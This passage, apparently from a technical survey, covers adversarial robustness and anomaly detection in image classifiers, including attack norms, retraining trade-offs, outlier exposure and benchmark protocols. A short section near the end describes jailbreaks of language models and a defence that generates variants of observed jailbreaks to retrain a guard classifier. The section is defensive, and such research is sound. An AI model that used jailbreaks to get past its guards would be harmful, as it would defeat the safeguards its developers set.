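| Type | What the attack limits |
|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | The largest change to any pixel value |
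| $L_2$ | The square root of the sum of squared changes |
| $L_1$ | The sum of the absolute changes |
| JPEG | The largest change to any of the numbers that JPEG compression uses to describe the picture |
| Elastic | How far pixels move in a smooth warping of the picture |

One study trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one type of attack up to a given strength, and then ran all 32 attacks on every network. Training against strong elastic attacks generally improved accuracy on strong elastic attacks and lowered it on every other type, so an engineer who tested only on strong elastic attacks would have seen the improvement and missed the losses.

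The attack used in training also affected how far the benefit spread. Compared with networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, networks trained against $L_2$ attacks did slightly worse on $L_\infty$ attacks but better on all the other types. Kang and colleagues warn that such comparisons depend on the attack strengths a researcher picks, and recommend testing a wide range of strengths.

Two 2025 studies with CIFAR-10 limited $L_\infty$ attacks to 8/255 per pixel value but differed on $L_2$ attacks. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues) allowed $L_2$ attacks up to a size of 1.0, while *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues) allowed only 0.5.

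| Study | Training | Accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack | Accuracy under $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Against $L_\infty$ | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | Against $L_2$ | 39.5% | 47.8% |
| Dai and colleagues | Against $L_\infty$ | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Dai and colleagues | Against $L_2$ | 29.4% | 70.0% |

Some robustness carries over in every case, and the gain is large from a starting point of zero. But $L_2$ training carries over better in the first study, and $L_\infty$ training in the second. The smaller $L_2$ limit probably explains most of this difference, since it makes the $L_2$ attack easier to resist and $L_2$ training less demanding.

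The $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ limits also allow different changes to a picture. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, as the $L_\infty$ limit allows, gives an $L_2$ size of 1.74, which exceeds either $L_2$ limit. An $L_2$ limit of 1.0 allows an attacker to change a single value from its minimum to its maximum, which is about 32 times the largest change the $L_\infty$ limit allows to any one value.

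Lin and colleagues do not train against attacks. Their method rebuilds each picture from a coarse version to remove the attacker's changes, then passes it to an ordinary classifier. It scored 73.2% under the $L_\infty$ attack and 67.0% under the $L_2$ attack on a random sample of 512 pictures. The rebuilding takes extra computation for every picture, and the defence still needs tests against attacks designed around it.

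### When two repairs conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resisting one kind of attack can make it impossible to resist another. Their proof uses an artificial task with two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

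With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But for an example labelled +1, the sum of the weak features averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore use either the strong feature or the sum.

An $L_\infty$ attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can move the average sum from 200 to −200 but can hardly affect the strong feature, so relying on the strong feature protects against this attacker. It doesn't protect against an $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2, who can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Relying on the sum does, because this attacker can move it by at most 2.

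No classifier can do well against both attacks. An input might have a strong feature of +1 and weak features drawn from a distribution with mean −0.02. It could be a +1 example after the $L_\infty$ attacker has shifted its weak features, or a −1 example after the $L_1$ attacker has flipped its strong feature. The two attacks produce identical distributions of inputs with opposite correct labels. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, so its average error rate is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

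Real pictures are more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh say that their task does not prove what must happen in practice. They did find a milder conflict on real data, where networks they trained against several kinds of attack usually had an additional error of 5% to 10% compared with networks trained against each kind alone.

The result on handwritten digits was much worse. A network trained against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together labelled only about half of the attacked digits correctly. Part of the cause was gradient masking, in which a network learns weights whose gradients do not help an attack find failures. Training then finds few failures and the network looks robust, but an attack that does not use gradients still succeeds. Retraining can only repair the failures that the search finds, and here training had made the search less effective.

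Tramèr and Boneh point out that combining two networks, each robust to one kind of attack, may not avoid the conflict. The combination may resist neither attack, presumably because each attack can still fool one of the networks. They also found that a mixture of weaker attacks, such as a slight rotation with a little noise, can defeat a network that withstands either attack alone at full strength. Even a complete list of single changes would therefore leave out many failures.

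*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) still lists poor transfer between norms and lower accuracy on ordinary pictures as two major limitations of adversarial training. To address them, it trains a separate copy of the network for each goal and periodically averages the copies' weights.

### Noise, blur and warping

Ordinary image damage, such as dirt on a lens, is not chosen to fool a particular network the way an adversarial attack is. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) studied six more ordinary changes: elastic warping, a wave-like distortion, a large dot that hides part of the picture, Gaussian noise, reduced colour saturation and blur. They adjusted the strength of each change, and of an adversarial attack, until it lowered the original network's accuracy by 10%. They then retrained networks on a mixture of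 normal and altered pictures from five datasets.

Training on elastic warping, the wave or the hidden patch helped most with changes that the network had not trained on. Training on Gaussian noise helped least, and on a set of animal photographs it made the results on unseen changes worse. Most of the other kinds of training did little to help the network handle Gaussian noise. Training on noise may work better when the noise is carefully tuned. Gulshad and colleagues cite earlier work by Rusak and colleagues in which tuned Gaussian noise also helped with other natural changes.

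Adversarial training made the networks worse on the natural changes, in some cases doubling the loss of accuracy. A 2019 study by Laugros and colleagues found no such harm. Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that they matched strengths and the earlier study did not.

They also report transfer in the reverse direction, from natural changes to adversarial attacks. On photographs of birds and cars, training on any of the six changes recovered all the accuracy lost to the attack. This is hard to believe without more detail, because they do not say whether they computed new attacks against the retrained network. If they reused the pictures that had fooled the original network, the retrained one could have classified them correctly just because its weights were different, without being more robust.

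Training on elastic warping was among the most useful kinds of training in Gulshad and colleagues' experiment, but it harmed every other kind of robustness in Kang and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Gulshad and colleagues used random warping of moderate strength and kept normal pictures in the training data, while Kang and colleagues searched for the most damaging warp, allowed much stronger ones, and trained only on altered pictures. A network that must recognise badly warped objects may learn to ignore fine shape, which it needs when the picture is noisy but not warped.

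### Realistic and unrealistic failures

The quality of the failures matters as well as their kind. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, compared their tool, DeepWalk, with four others that generate failures by changing existing pictures. DeepWalk trains an image generator that represents a picture as a short list of numbers (120 in the main experiments). It finds the list for a real photograph, changes the numbers slightly and generates a new picture from them. A dog that was standing in the photograph may be lying down or facing the other way in the new picture, but it should still look like a dog.

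The other tools change the picture more directly, with noise, altered regions, or shifts and rotations. Yuan and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on the failures from each tool and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures:

| Source of the added failures | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 76.15% | 93.77% |
| DeepWalk, all failures | 83.28% | 94.07% |
| DeepWalk, 7,000 or 2,000 failures | 80.75% | 93.96% |
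| DeepHunter | 78.86% | 93.86% |
| TensorFuzz | 78.32% | 93.83% |
| DeepSmart | 72.90% | 93.73% |
| DeepTest | 72.16% | 93.24% |

The smaller DeepWalk samples make the comparison fair, since DeepHunter found 7,455 failures on ImageNet and 2,011 on CIFAR-10. DeepWalk still did better. TensorFuzz did almost as well as DeepHunter on ImageNet with about a tenth as many failures, so a larger collection isn't necessarily much better.

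Yuan and colleagues think that DeepSmart and DeepTest lowered accuracy because they often damaged the objects in the pictures. DeepTest could repeatedly rotate and shear a picture of a dog until the dog was unrecognisable but keep the label "dog". Training on such a picture teaches the network something false. This explanation is consistent with the benefit that Tian and colleagues found with fog, because fog doesn't change the correct steering angle, although a change that is safe for one task may make the original answer wrong in another.

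A gain of seven percentage points on ImageNet is surprisingly large for fewer than 20,000 added pictures, and it would be easier to interpret alongside results from a network retrained equally long without them. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures, not on new kinds of failure. Like Attaoui and colleagues' work with simulated streets, it is good evidence that retraining on artificial failures can help a network with real pictures from a familiar source.

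### Repairing one attack after another

A deployed system will meet new failures after each repair, so engineers need to know how a second repair affects the first. Dai and colleagues trained a network against $L_2$ attacks and then fine-tuned it (trained it a little more) on three other attacks in turn. These included a spatial attack, which moves pixels slightly, and a colour attack, which changes the picture's colours.

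They also tried adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \big\|h(x') - h(x_i)\big\|_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of logits, $C(x_i)$ is the set of altered copies that the current attack may produce from picture $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If an attack moves a dog's logits from (5, 1) to (3, 2), the network still labels the picture "dog", but the distance of 2.24 between the two lists adds to the loss. The network therefore learns to keep its logits steady as well as to give the right label.

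The table shows results for two networks through the sequence, one without the penalty and one with it. The last column is the share of pictures each network labels correctly under all four attacks.

| Latest training | Penalty | $L_2$ | Spatial | $L_\infty$ | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | no | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Spatial | no | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
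| $L_\infty$ | no | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Colour | no | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| $L_2$ | yes | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Spatial | yes | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |
| $L_\infty$ | yes | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6% | 36.6% |
| Colour | yes | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |

Without the penalty, the network became robust to the spatial attack after training on it, but lost nearly all of that robustness two repairs later. In contrast, $L_2$ accuracy fell to 45.5% after training on the spatial attack and recovered to 70.5% after training on $L_\infty$ attacks alone. The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks both make limited changes to pixel values, so a repair for one evidently helps against the other.

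The penalty produced the most encouraging result in this literature. It raised the accuracy of a network trained only on $L_2$ attacks from 2.1% to 48.2% on the spatial attack, which was not in its training data, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%. The size of the gain depends on the setting. In a separate test with half the penalty weight, accuracy on the spatial attack was 17.4%.

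Dai and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem that bounds the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. The bound is a constant times the sum of two average distances, plus a small sampling term, where each distance is how far one of the attacks can move the logits. This makes it plausible that steadier logits help in general, but the penalty limits only the distance for the known attack. If an unknown attack can still move the logits a long way, the bound is too large to be useful.

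Keeping old attacks in the training data helped too. When Dai and colleagues mixed earlier attacks into each round and favoured those that caused the most errors, the final accuracy under all four attacks was 29.4% without the penalty and 34.9% with it. Training a new network on all four from the beginning reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27.

The gains look smaller against a longer list of attacks. Dai and colleagues tested networks on twelve, including eight from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in 2019. These eight include artificial snow, wood-grain patterns and kaleidoscope shapes. A network trained against $L_2$ attacks without a penalty averaged 44% accuracy over the twelve attacks, but it labelled only 0.1% of pictures correctly under all of them. The best variant tested labelled 8.4% correctly under all twelve. Every network in the comparison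 had adversarial training, so it is unclear how much of the 44% came from that training.

### When a repair carries over

Retraining on a known failure helps with an unseen one when both depend on the same features and require the same change in how the network uses them. Pictures in the same cluster usually meet this condition, and $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks partly meet it. If fixing one failure requires the network to rely more on a feature and fixing another requires it to rely less on that feature, as in Tramèr and Boneh's example, fixing one makes the other worse. The added examples also need correct labels, and the training data should still contain ordinary pictures and earlier failures.

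Engineers cannot reliably judge by eye whether two failures depend on the same features. Elastic warping and the wave distortion look much alike, but Gulshad and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, training on either one did not help with the other.

A varied collection of failures is therefore a better bet than many copies of one. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure variety with the geometric diversity of a set $S$:

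$$G(S) = \det\big(V V^\top\big)$$

Each row of $V$ holds the features of one picture. Two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while two with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01. In random samples of test pictures, more diverse samples tended to contain more distinct faults, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.37 for the two networks examined in most detail. This relationship is weak, but it was more consistent than the one for neuron coverage, and engineers can calculate diversity without labelled pictures.

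Engineers can measure whether retraining on some kinds of failure fixes others in their own system by leaving out one kind at a time. They might retrain a pedestrian detector on every known kind of failure except missed people using walking frames, test it on people using walking frames, and compare it with a detector retrained for equally long without any of the failures. Repeating this for each kind gives an estimate of how much the next retraining will help with new kinds of failure. The estimate will be too optimistic if undiscovered failures resemble the known ones less than the known ones resemble each other.

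## Whether detectors trained on known anomalies catch new ones

Engineers can also use collected failures to train a detector. This looks easier than repairing the network, because a detector only has to flag unfamiliar inputs, not label them correctly. But the detector may learn only what the known anomalies look like, which is why Breitenstein and colleagues preferred detectors that learn from normal data alone.

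In experiments, training a detector on a wide variety of outliers usually helps it catch other kinds of anomalies too, but training it on only one kind can make it much worse at catching the rest.

### Outlier exposure

The best-known method is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They take a trained classifier and continue its training on its usual data plus a large set of unrelated outliers. For the usual data, the network still learns the right labels. For the outliers, it learns to divide its probability evenly among the classes. With $K$ classes, training minimises

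$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{outlier}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when every class gets a probability of $1/K$, and its weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images.

Suppose the outliers for the cat-and-dog classifier include a picture of a teapot, which the network labels "dog" with a probability of 98%. The outlier term for the teapot is 1.97, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network gave each class 50%. Training therefore lowers the "dog" logit and raises the "cat" logit until they are nearly equal, and the teapot's softmax score rises from 0.02 towards 0.5. This training is intended to give a high score to an airplane as well, even though no airplane was among the outliers.

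Hendrycks and colleagues tested each classifier on several sets of anomalies that they had kept out of training, and did not tune the method to suit them. The table gives the share of normal images that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. (They call this FPR95, but it is not the FPR@95 of the OpenOOD results, which fixes the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts.)

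| Known classes | False alarms before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The method also worked on text. A movie review classifier originally raised false alarms on 75% of normal reviews when set to catch 90% of anomalies. Training it with Wikipedia sentences as outliers reduced that to 27%.

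These are large gains, but the test anomalies may not have been very new to the networks. The training outliers for the first three classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, and those for the other two came from about 22,000 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that overlapped with other datasets in the experiments, but collections this broad probably still contained pictures that resembled many of the test anomalies. The house-number classifier is a better example of transfer, because it learned to detect emojis and letters from street signs even though its training outliers were natural photographs.

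Artificial outliers were much less useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new anomalies. The loss measures only how well the network separates the training outliers from normal data, so if one cue is enough for that, training does not push the network to learn others.

The same idea can help density models, which may give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they were trained on. These models have no classes, so Hendrycks and colleagues add a penalty whenever an outlier's log likelihood is not lower than a normal image's by a set margin. They report that this reduces the problem.

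### How few outliers can suffice

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) found that a few dozen example anomalies can be enough to train a detector to catch new kinds, even though an anomaly can be anything. They used a common test in which one class of a dataset is normal and all the others are anomalies. For example, a detector might learn from pictures of dogs and a set of random photographs, and then have to tell new pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, trucks and airplanes. None of the random photographs showed the classes used as test anomalies.

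One of their detectors was an ordinary two-class classifier, trained to separate normal images from outliers. Another, the hypersphere classifier, builds on Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to place normal images near a fixed centre in feature space and uses the squared distance from the centre as the anomaly score. The hypersphere classifier also pushes outliers away. With the centre at zero, the loss for one image with features $\phi(x)$ is

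$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \|\phi(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is normal} \\ -\log\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the loss, and one at a squared distance of 4 adds only 0.02.

The hypersphere classifier should be safer when the training outliers don't represent new anomalies well. Suppose there is one feature, normal images have values near 0, and the training outliers have values near 5. A two-class classifier might put its boundary at 2.5 and accept everything below it, including a new anomaly at −5. A hypersphere centered at 0 with a radius of 2.5 would reject that anomaly as well as the outliers near 5.

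On photographs, this advantage disappeared when there were plenty of outliers. On CIFAR-10, the two-class classifier had an average AUROC of 0.961 and the hypersphere classifier 0.959, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method without outliers. On 30 ImageNet classes, they scored 0.977 and 0.973, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier method, which also used outliers. The two-class classifier needed only 64 random photographs to beat the earlier methods on ImageNet, and 128 to be competitive on CIFAR-10. Even outliers from a single class gave surprisingly good results, although more variety generally helped.

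Ruff and colleagues think a few photographs are so informative because each contains details at many scales. A photograph of a teapot has fine textures, edges, curves and an overall shape, and most of these differ from a dog's. To test this, they blurred the 64 ImageNet outliers, which removes the fine details first. Detection dropped sharply after a little blurring, and with enough blurring the hypersphere classifier did better than the two-class one. On handwritten digits, which have little fine detail, the hypersphere classifier was better with or without blurring.

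The ImageNet test favours outlier exposure because the outliers and the test anomalies came from different classes of the same large collection, so both were ordinary photographs of objects. A factory camera used to find scratches on metal parts would face anomalies that no random photograph resembles. Ruff and colleagues recommend moving to harder benchmarks, such as one for industrial inspection, and do not claim that a two-class classifier is the general solution.

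Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, also warn that outliers may represent the real anomalies poorly, especially when the normal data are not natural images. For natural images, the choice of outliers seems to matter less. When they replaced 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer available, with the much smaller CIFAR-100, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.961 to 0.960.

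### When known anomalies make detection worse

An engineering team often has examples of only one or two kinds of anomaly. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) studied this situation by training one detector on normal data alone and another on the same data plus one class of labelled anomalies. They set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and measured its detection rate for each class of anomaly.

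One dataset contains measurements of mobile-phone radio spectrum during normal use and four kinds of misuse, two narrowband and two wideband. The table compares Deep SVDD, which is trained to map normal data close to a central point, with Deep SAD, a version that is also trained to map known anomalies away from that point.

| Kind of misuse | Normal data only | With one narrowband kind (10 ms) | With one wideband kind (clear path) |
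|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, blocked path | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, clear path | 99% | 50% | 100% |

After training on the 10 ms narrowband signals, the detector caught nearly all of them and the similar 5 ms signals, but it missed at least half of the wideband misuse, which it had caught almost every time before. Training on a wideband kind of misuse did not cause a similar drop in detection, but it helped little against narrowband misuse.

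Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. With tops as the normal class, the detection rates were:

| Test anomaly | Normal data only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
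| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

An average would hide most of these differences. Training with shirts raised the mean detection rate for the eight other kinds only from 38% to 40%, because gains on pullovers and coats roughly offset losses on boots, sneakers and trousers. Training with both shirts and sneakers helped much more, raising the mean for the seven remaining kinds from 35% to 66%, but detection of trousers, which are not much like either, fell from 32% to 5%. Ruff and colleagues reported averages over all the anomaly classes, so their results do not rule out similar losses on particular kinds.

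Training on known anomalies reduced detection of new ones most when the known anomalies resembled the normal data, as shirts resemble tops. Ye and colleagues saw this in all three of their datasets and with six detection methods, though the size of the losses varied. When the normal data were satellite images of very damp grey soil, Deep SVDD detected 96% of cotton crops without using known anomalies, while Deep SAD, trained with damp grey soil as the known anomaly, detected 80%. Using red soil, which looks quite different, raised detection of every other kind of anomaly. Dissimilar anomalies sometimes reduced detection too. A hypersphere classifier trained with sneakers as the known anomaly detected 11% of trousers on average, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD.

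This is a problem for engineers, because they most want to add the anomalies their detector misses, and those tend to resemble normal data. Deep SVDD caught only 9% of shirts, 3% of the 10 ms signals and 12% of damp grey soil, and these were the three classes that harmed detection when added to training.

### How the scores change

A detector's performance depends on how the scores of normal and anomalous inputs are distributed, and training on known anomalies can change both. Suppose that normal scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and that the scores of one kind of anomaly have mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. If the threshold accepts a share $q$ of normal inputs, the formula of Ye and colleagues gives

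$$\text{detection rate} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0 + \sigma_0\,\Phi^{-1}(q) - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, $q$ is 0.95 and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is 1.645, so the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above the normal mean.

The invented scores below show how training with shirts could affect the detection of boots:

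| | Before training with shirts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of tops (normal) | mean 10, deviation 2 | mean 10, deviation 4 |
| Threshold | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| Scores of shirts | mean 11, deviation 2 | mean 20, deviation 4 |
| Shirts detected | 13% | 80% |
| Scores of boots | mean 16, deviation 2 | mean 16, deviation 2 |
| Boots detected | 91% | 39% |

The boots' scores have not changed. Tops and shirts look alike, so a network that learns to push shirts away from the centre may push some tops away too. The scores of tops then spread out, and the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%, so most boots now fall below it. Ye and colleagues define the relative scoring bias as the difference between two detectors' detection rates. For boots, it is 39% − 91%, or −52 percentage points.

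Detection can also fall because the anomalies' own scores drop. The network may come to rely on collars and buttons, which separate shirts from tops, and pay less attention to overall shape. If the scores of tops stayed as they were and the boots' mean fell from 16 to 13, the detector would catch only 44% of boots. Sneakers are already easy to tell from tops, so training with them probably requires a much smaller change to the scores. (Real scores are less neatly bell-shaped than the formula assumes, as Ye and colleagues found, so it gives only a rough picture.)

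A simple precaution is to keep the old detector alongside the new one and raise an alarm if either does. On the radio data, the pair would catch at least 99% of both wideband kinds, 99% of the 10 ms signals and 93% of the 5 ms signals. The false-alarm rate could reach 10%, since each detector can raise false alarms on different inputs. Setting each threshold for a 2.5% false-alarm rate would keep the total within 5%, but the pair would catch fewer anomalies.

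Engineers can measure the relative scoring bias only for anomalies they already have. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of validation examples needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly with $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of anomalies among the examples and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples. The guarantee assumes that the validation anomalies are representative of those the detector will encounter, so it does not cover kinds that nobody has collected.

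### What outlier exposure costs the classifier

Outlier exposure uses the same network as both detector and classifier, so a change that improves detection can also affect the labels it assigns. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure and another without it. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six datasets with new classes, which included textures, house numbers and scenes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look unlike the natural images in the other datasets.

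However, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it lowered accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift. To test covariate shift, Li and colleagues gave both networks pictures of the known classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, snow and blur.

A likely reason is that a damaged picture of a cat shares some properties with outliers. An ordinary network might give it a 70% probability of being a cat. A network that has learned to assign lower confidence to anything unusual might give it 52%, so a little more fog could change the label.

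Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a negligible effect on accuracy, but they measured it only on normal inputs. They also fine-tuned an already trained image classifier for ten passes through the data, while Li and colleagues trained for a hundred passes and used two outliers for every normal picture. Both groups gave the outlier term a weight of 0.5. Shorter fine-tuning may therefore preserve more accuracy, although neither experiment tests this directly. Engineers can avoid losing accuracy by training a separate detector and leaving the classifier unchanged, but this requires extra computation.

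### Adding an "other" class

Outlier exposure still makes the network divide all of its probability among the known classes. An alternative is to add an "other" class and train the network to put outliers there. The cat-and-dog classifier could then give an airplane a high probability of being neither.

Li and colleagues tested this with very few classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and then showed it the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It correctly put bottles and cans into "other", since they resemble cups. It often failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than anything in the "other" class.

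This agrees with the results on clothes and radio signals, and with the fault-cluster experiment, where retraining on one group of errors helped mainly with other errors in that group. But the experiment used only two kinds of outlier, far fewer than anyone would use in practice. With thousands of varied outliers, the "other" class would presumably include some small furry animals, and the network would have to learn to distinguish a porcupine from them. The experiment shows why the choice of outliers matters but gives little evidence of how well a broad "other" class would work. The learnability theorems imply that no choice of outliers will cover every possible anomaly.

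### New adversarial attacks

Detectors of adversarial examples raise the same question, since attackers can switch to a method absent from the training data. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector against eight attacks on photographs of faces. The detector keeps most of CLIP fixed but adds a small trainable network to the image side and trainable word vectors to the text side, so that CLIP can compare a picture with the descriptions "clean" and "adversarial".

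Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on all eight. They report that after training on FGSM, a simple attack that takes a single step along the gradient, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. Its accuracy was only 94.47% on TIPIM, the attack least like FGSM. The average over all seven unseen attacks in their table is 98.83%, so the 99.80% figure evidently excludes the least similar attacks.

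| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on TIFGSM | Tested on TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% |
| PGD | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% |
| TIFGSM | 98.33% | 99.78% | 99.09% |
| TIPIM | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% |

The attacks in the table fall roughly into two families. Detectors transfer well between FGSM and PGD, and between TIFGSM and TIPIM, but less well from one family to the other. A detector trained on one attack from each family might do well on all eight. Attack strength also matters. In a second set of tests with a different limit on the size of the changes, the detector trained on FGSM reached 99.67% on TIPIM.

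Accuracy can be misleading here because the test sets contained far more adversarial pictures than clean ones. For the 94.47% result, Zhang and colleagues also report a macro-F1 score of 84.39%, which gives both classes equal weight. The scores across the table suggest that only about 7% of the pictures were clean, so a detector that called every picture adversarial would have been about 93% accurate. The actual detector was much better than that, since its scores are consistent with missing about 6% of TIPIM pictures and raising few false alarms. But with so few clean pictures, even a detector with 99.87% accuracy could have raised false alarms on almost 2% of them.

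All eight attacks also use gradients to make small changes to pixels, so they are much more alike than a sneaker and a shirt. None was designed to evade this detector, and Tramèr found that earlier detectors' results often did not hold up once attackers adapted to the detectors.

### Input classifiers for language models

People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. One defence is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens each request. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes updating the guard model quickly whenever a new jailbreak appears, instead of trying to block every jailbreak in advance.

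The method takes a few observed jailbreaks, automatically generates many similar ones (a step called jailbreak proliferation), and fine-tunes the guard on them. On the accompanying benchmark, this substantially reduced the success rate of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution jailbreaks but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Proliferation was important for catching new attempts when only a few examples were available. This fits the results on images, where detectors usually learned more from a varied set of outliers than from a narrow one.

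The test of out-of-distribution jailbreaks is encouraging, but detectors transfer more easily to variations on a known method than to entirely new methods, as the face detector's results also suggest. Rapid response depends less on transfer to entirely new methods, because its goal is to shorten the time before the guard can block a new method, which will sometimes work at first. If a new method appeared every 30 days and each update took two days, the service would be exposed to an unblocked method about 7% of the time.

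Somebody still has to notice the new jailbreak, and *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection as future research. The approach also depends on the first few failures being tolerable. They may be tolerable in a chat service that could leak only mildly harmful answers, but a car that misses a new kind of obstacle may crash before anyone can update its detector.

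## What benchmark scores say about performance in use

Engineers choosing a detector usually start from published benchmark scores. Those scores come from tests in which anomalies are common and were collected in advance. In deployment, anomalies are rare and of unknown kinds, so a detector that ranks near the top may still miss most of them, or raise so many false alarms that the few it catches are hard to pick out.

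### The standard protocol

Most recent comparisons follow a procedure like the one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Researchers choose one dataset as normal and train a classifier on it. They mix its test images with images from another dataset whose classes are new to the classifier, score all of them with the detector, and compute AUROC and FPR@95. They repeat this with several OOD datasets and average the results separately for the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

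ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other pictures resemble them. The benchmark therefore groups its OOD sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them. The sets on which detectors did worse are labelled near-OOD, so low near-OOD scores on ImageNet are partly a result of the grouping.

A common evaluation procedure is still a big improvement. The benchmark's developers reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found little agreement on which datasets to use. Some papers used resized pictures with visible artefacts, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the pictures show. Others tuned their detectors on the test anomalies, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN.

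*OpenOOD v1.5* sets aside anomalies for tuning, and their classes do not occur in the test. But these anomalies come from the same collections as some of the test anomalies. For ImageNet, researchers tune on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and test on the rest of that collection, among others, so the scores may still be too optimistic.

### Normal objects among the anomalies

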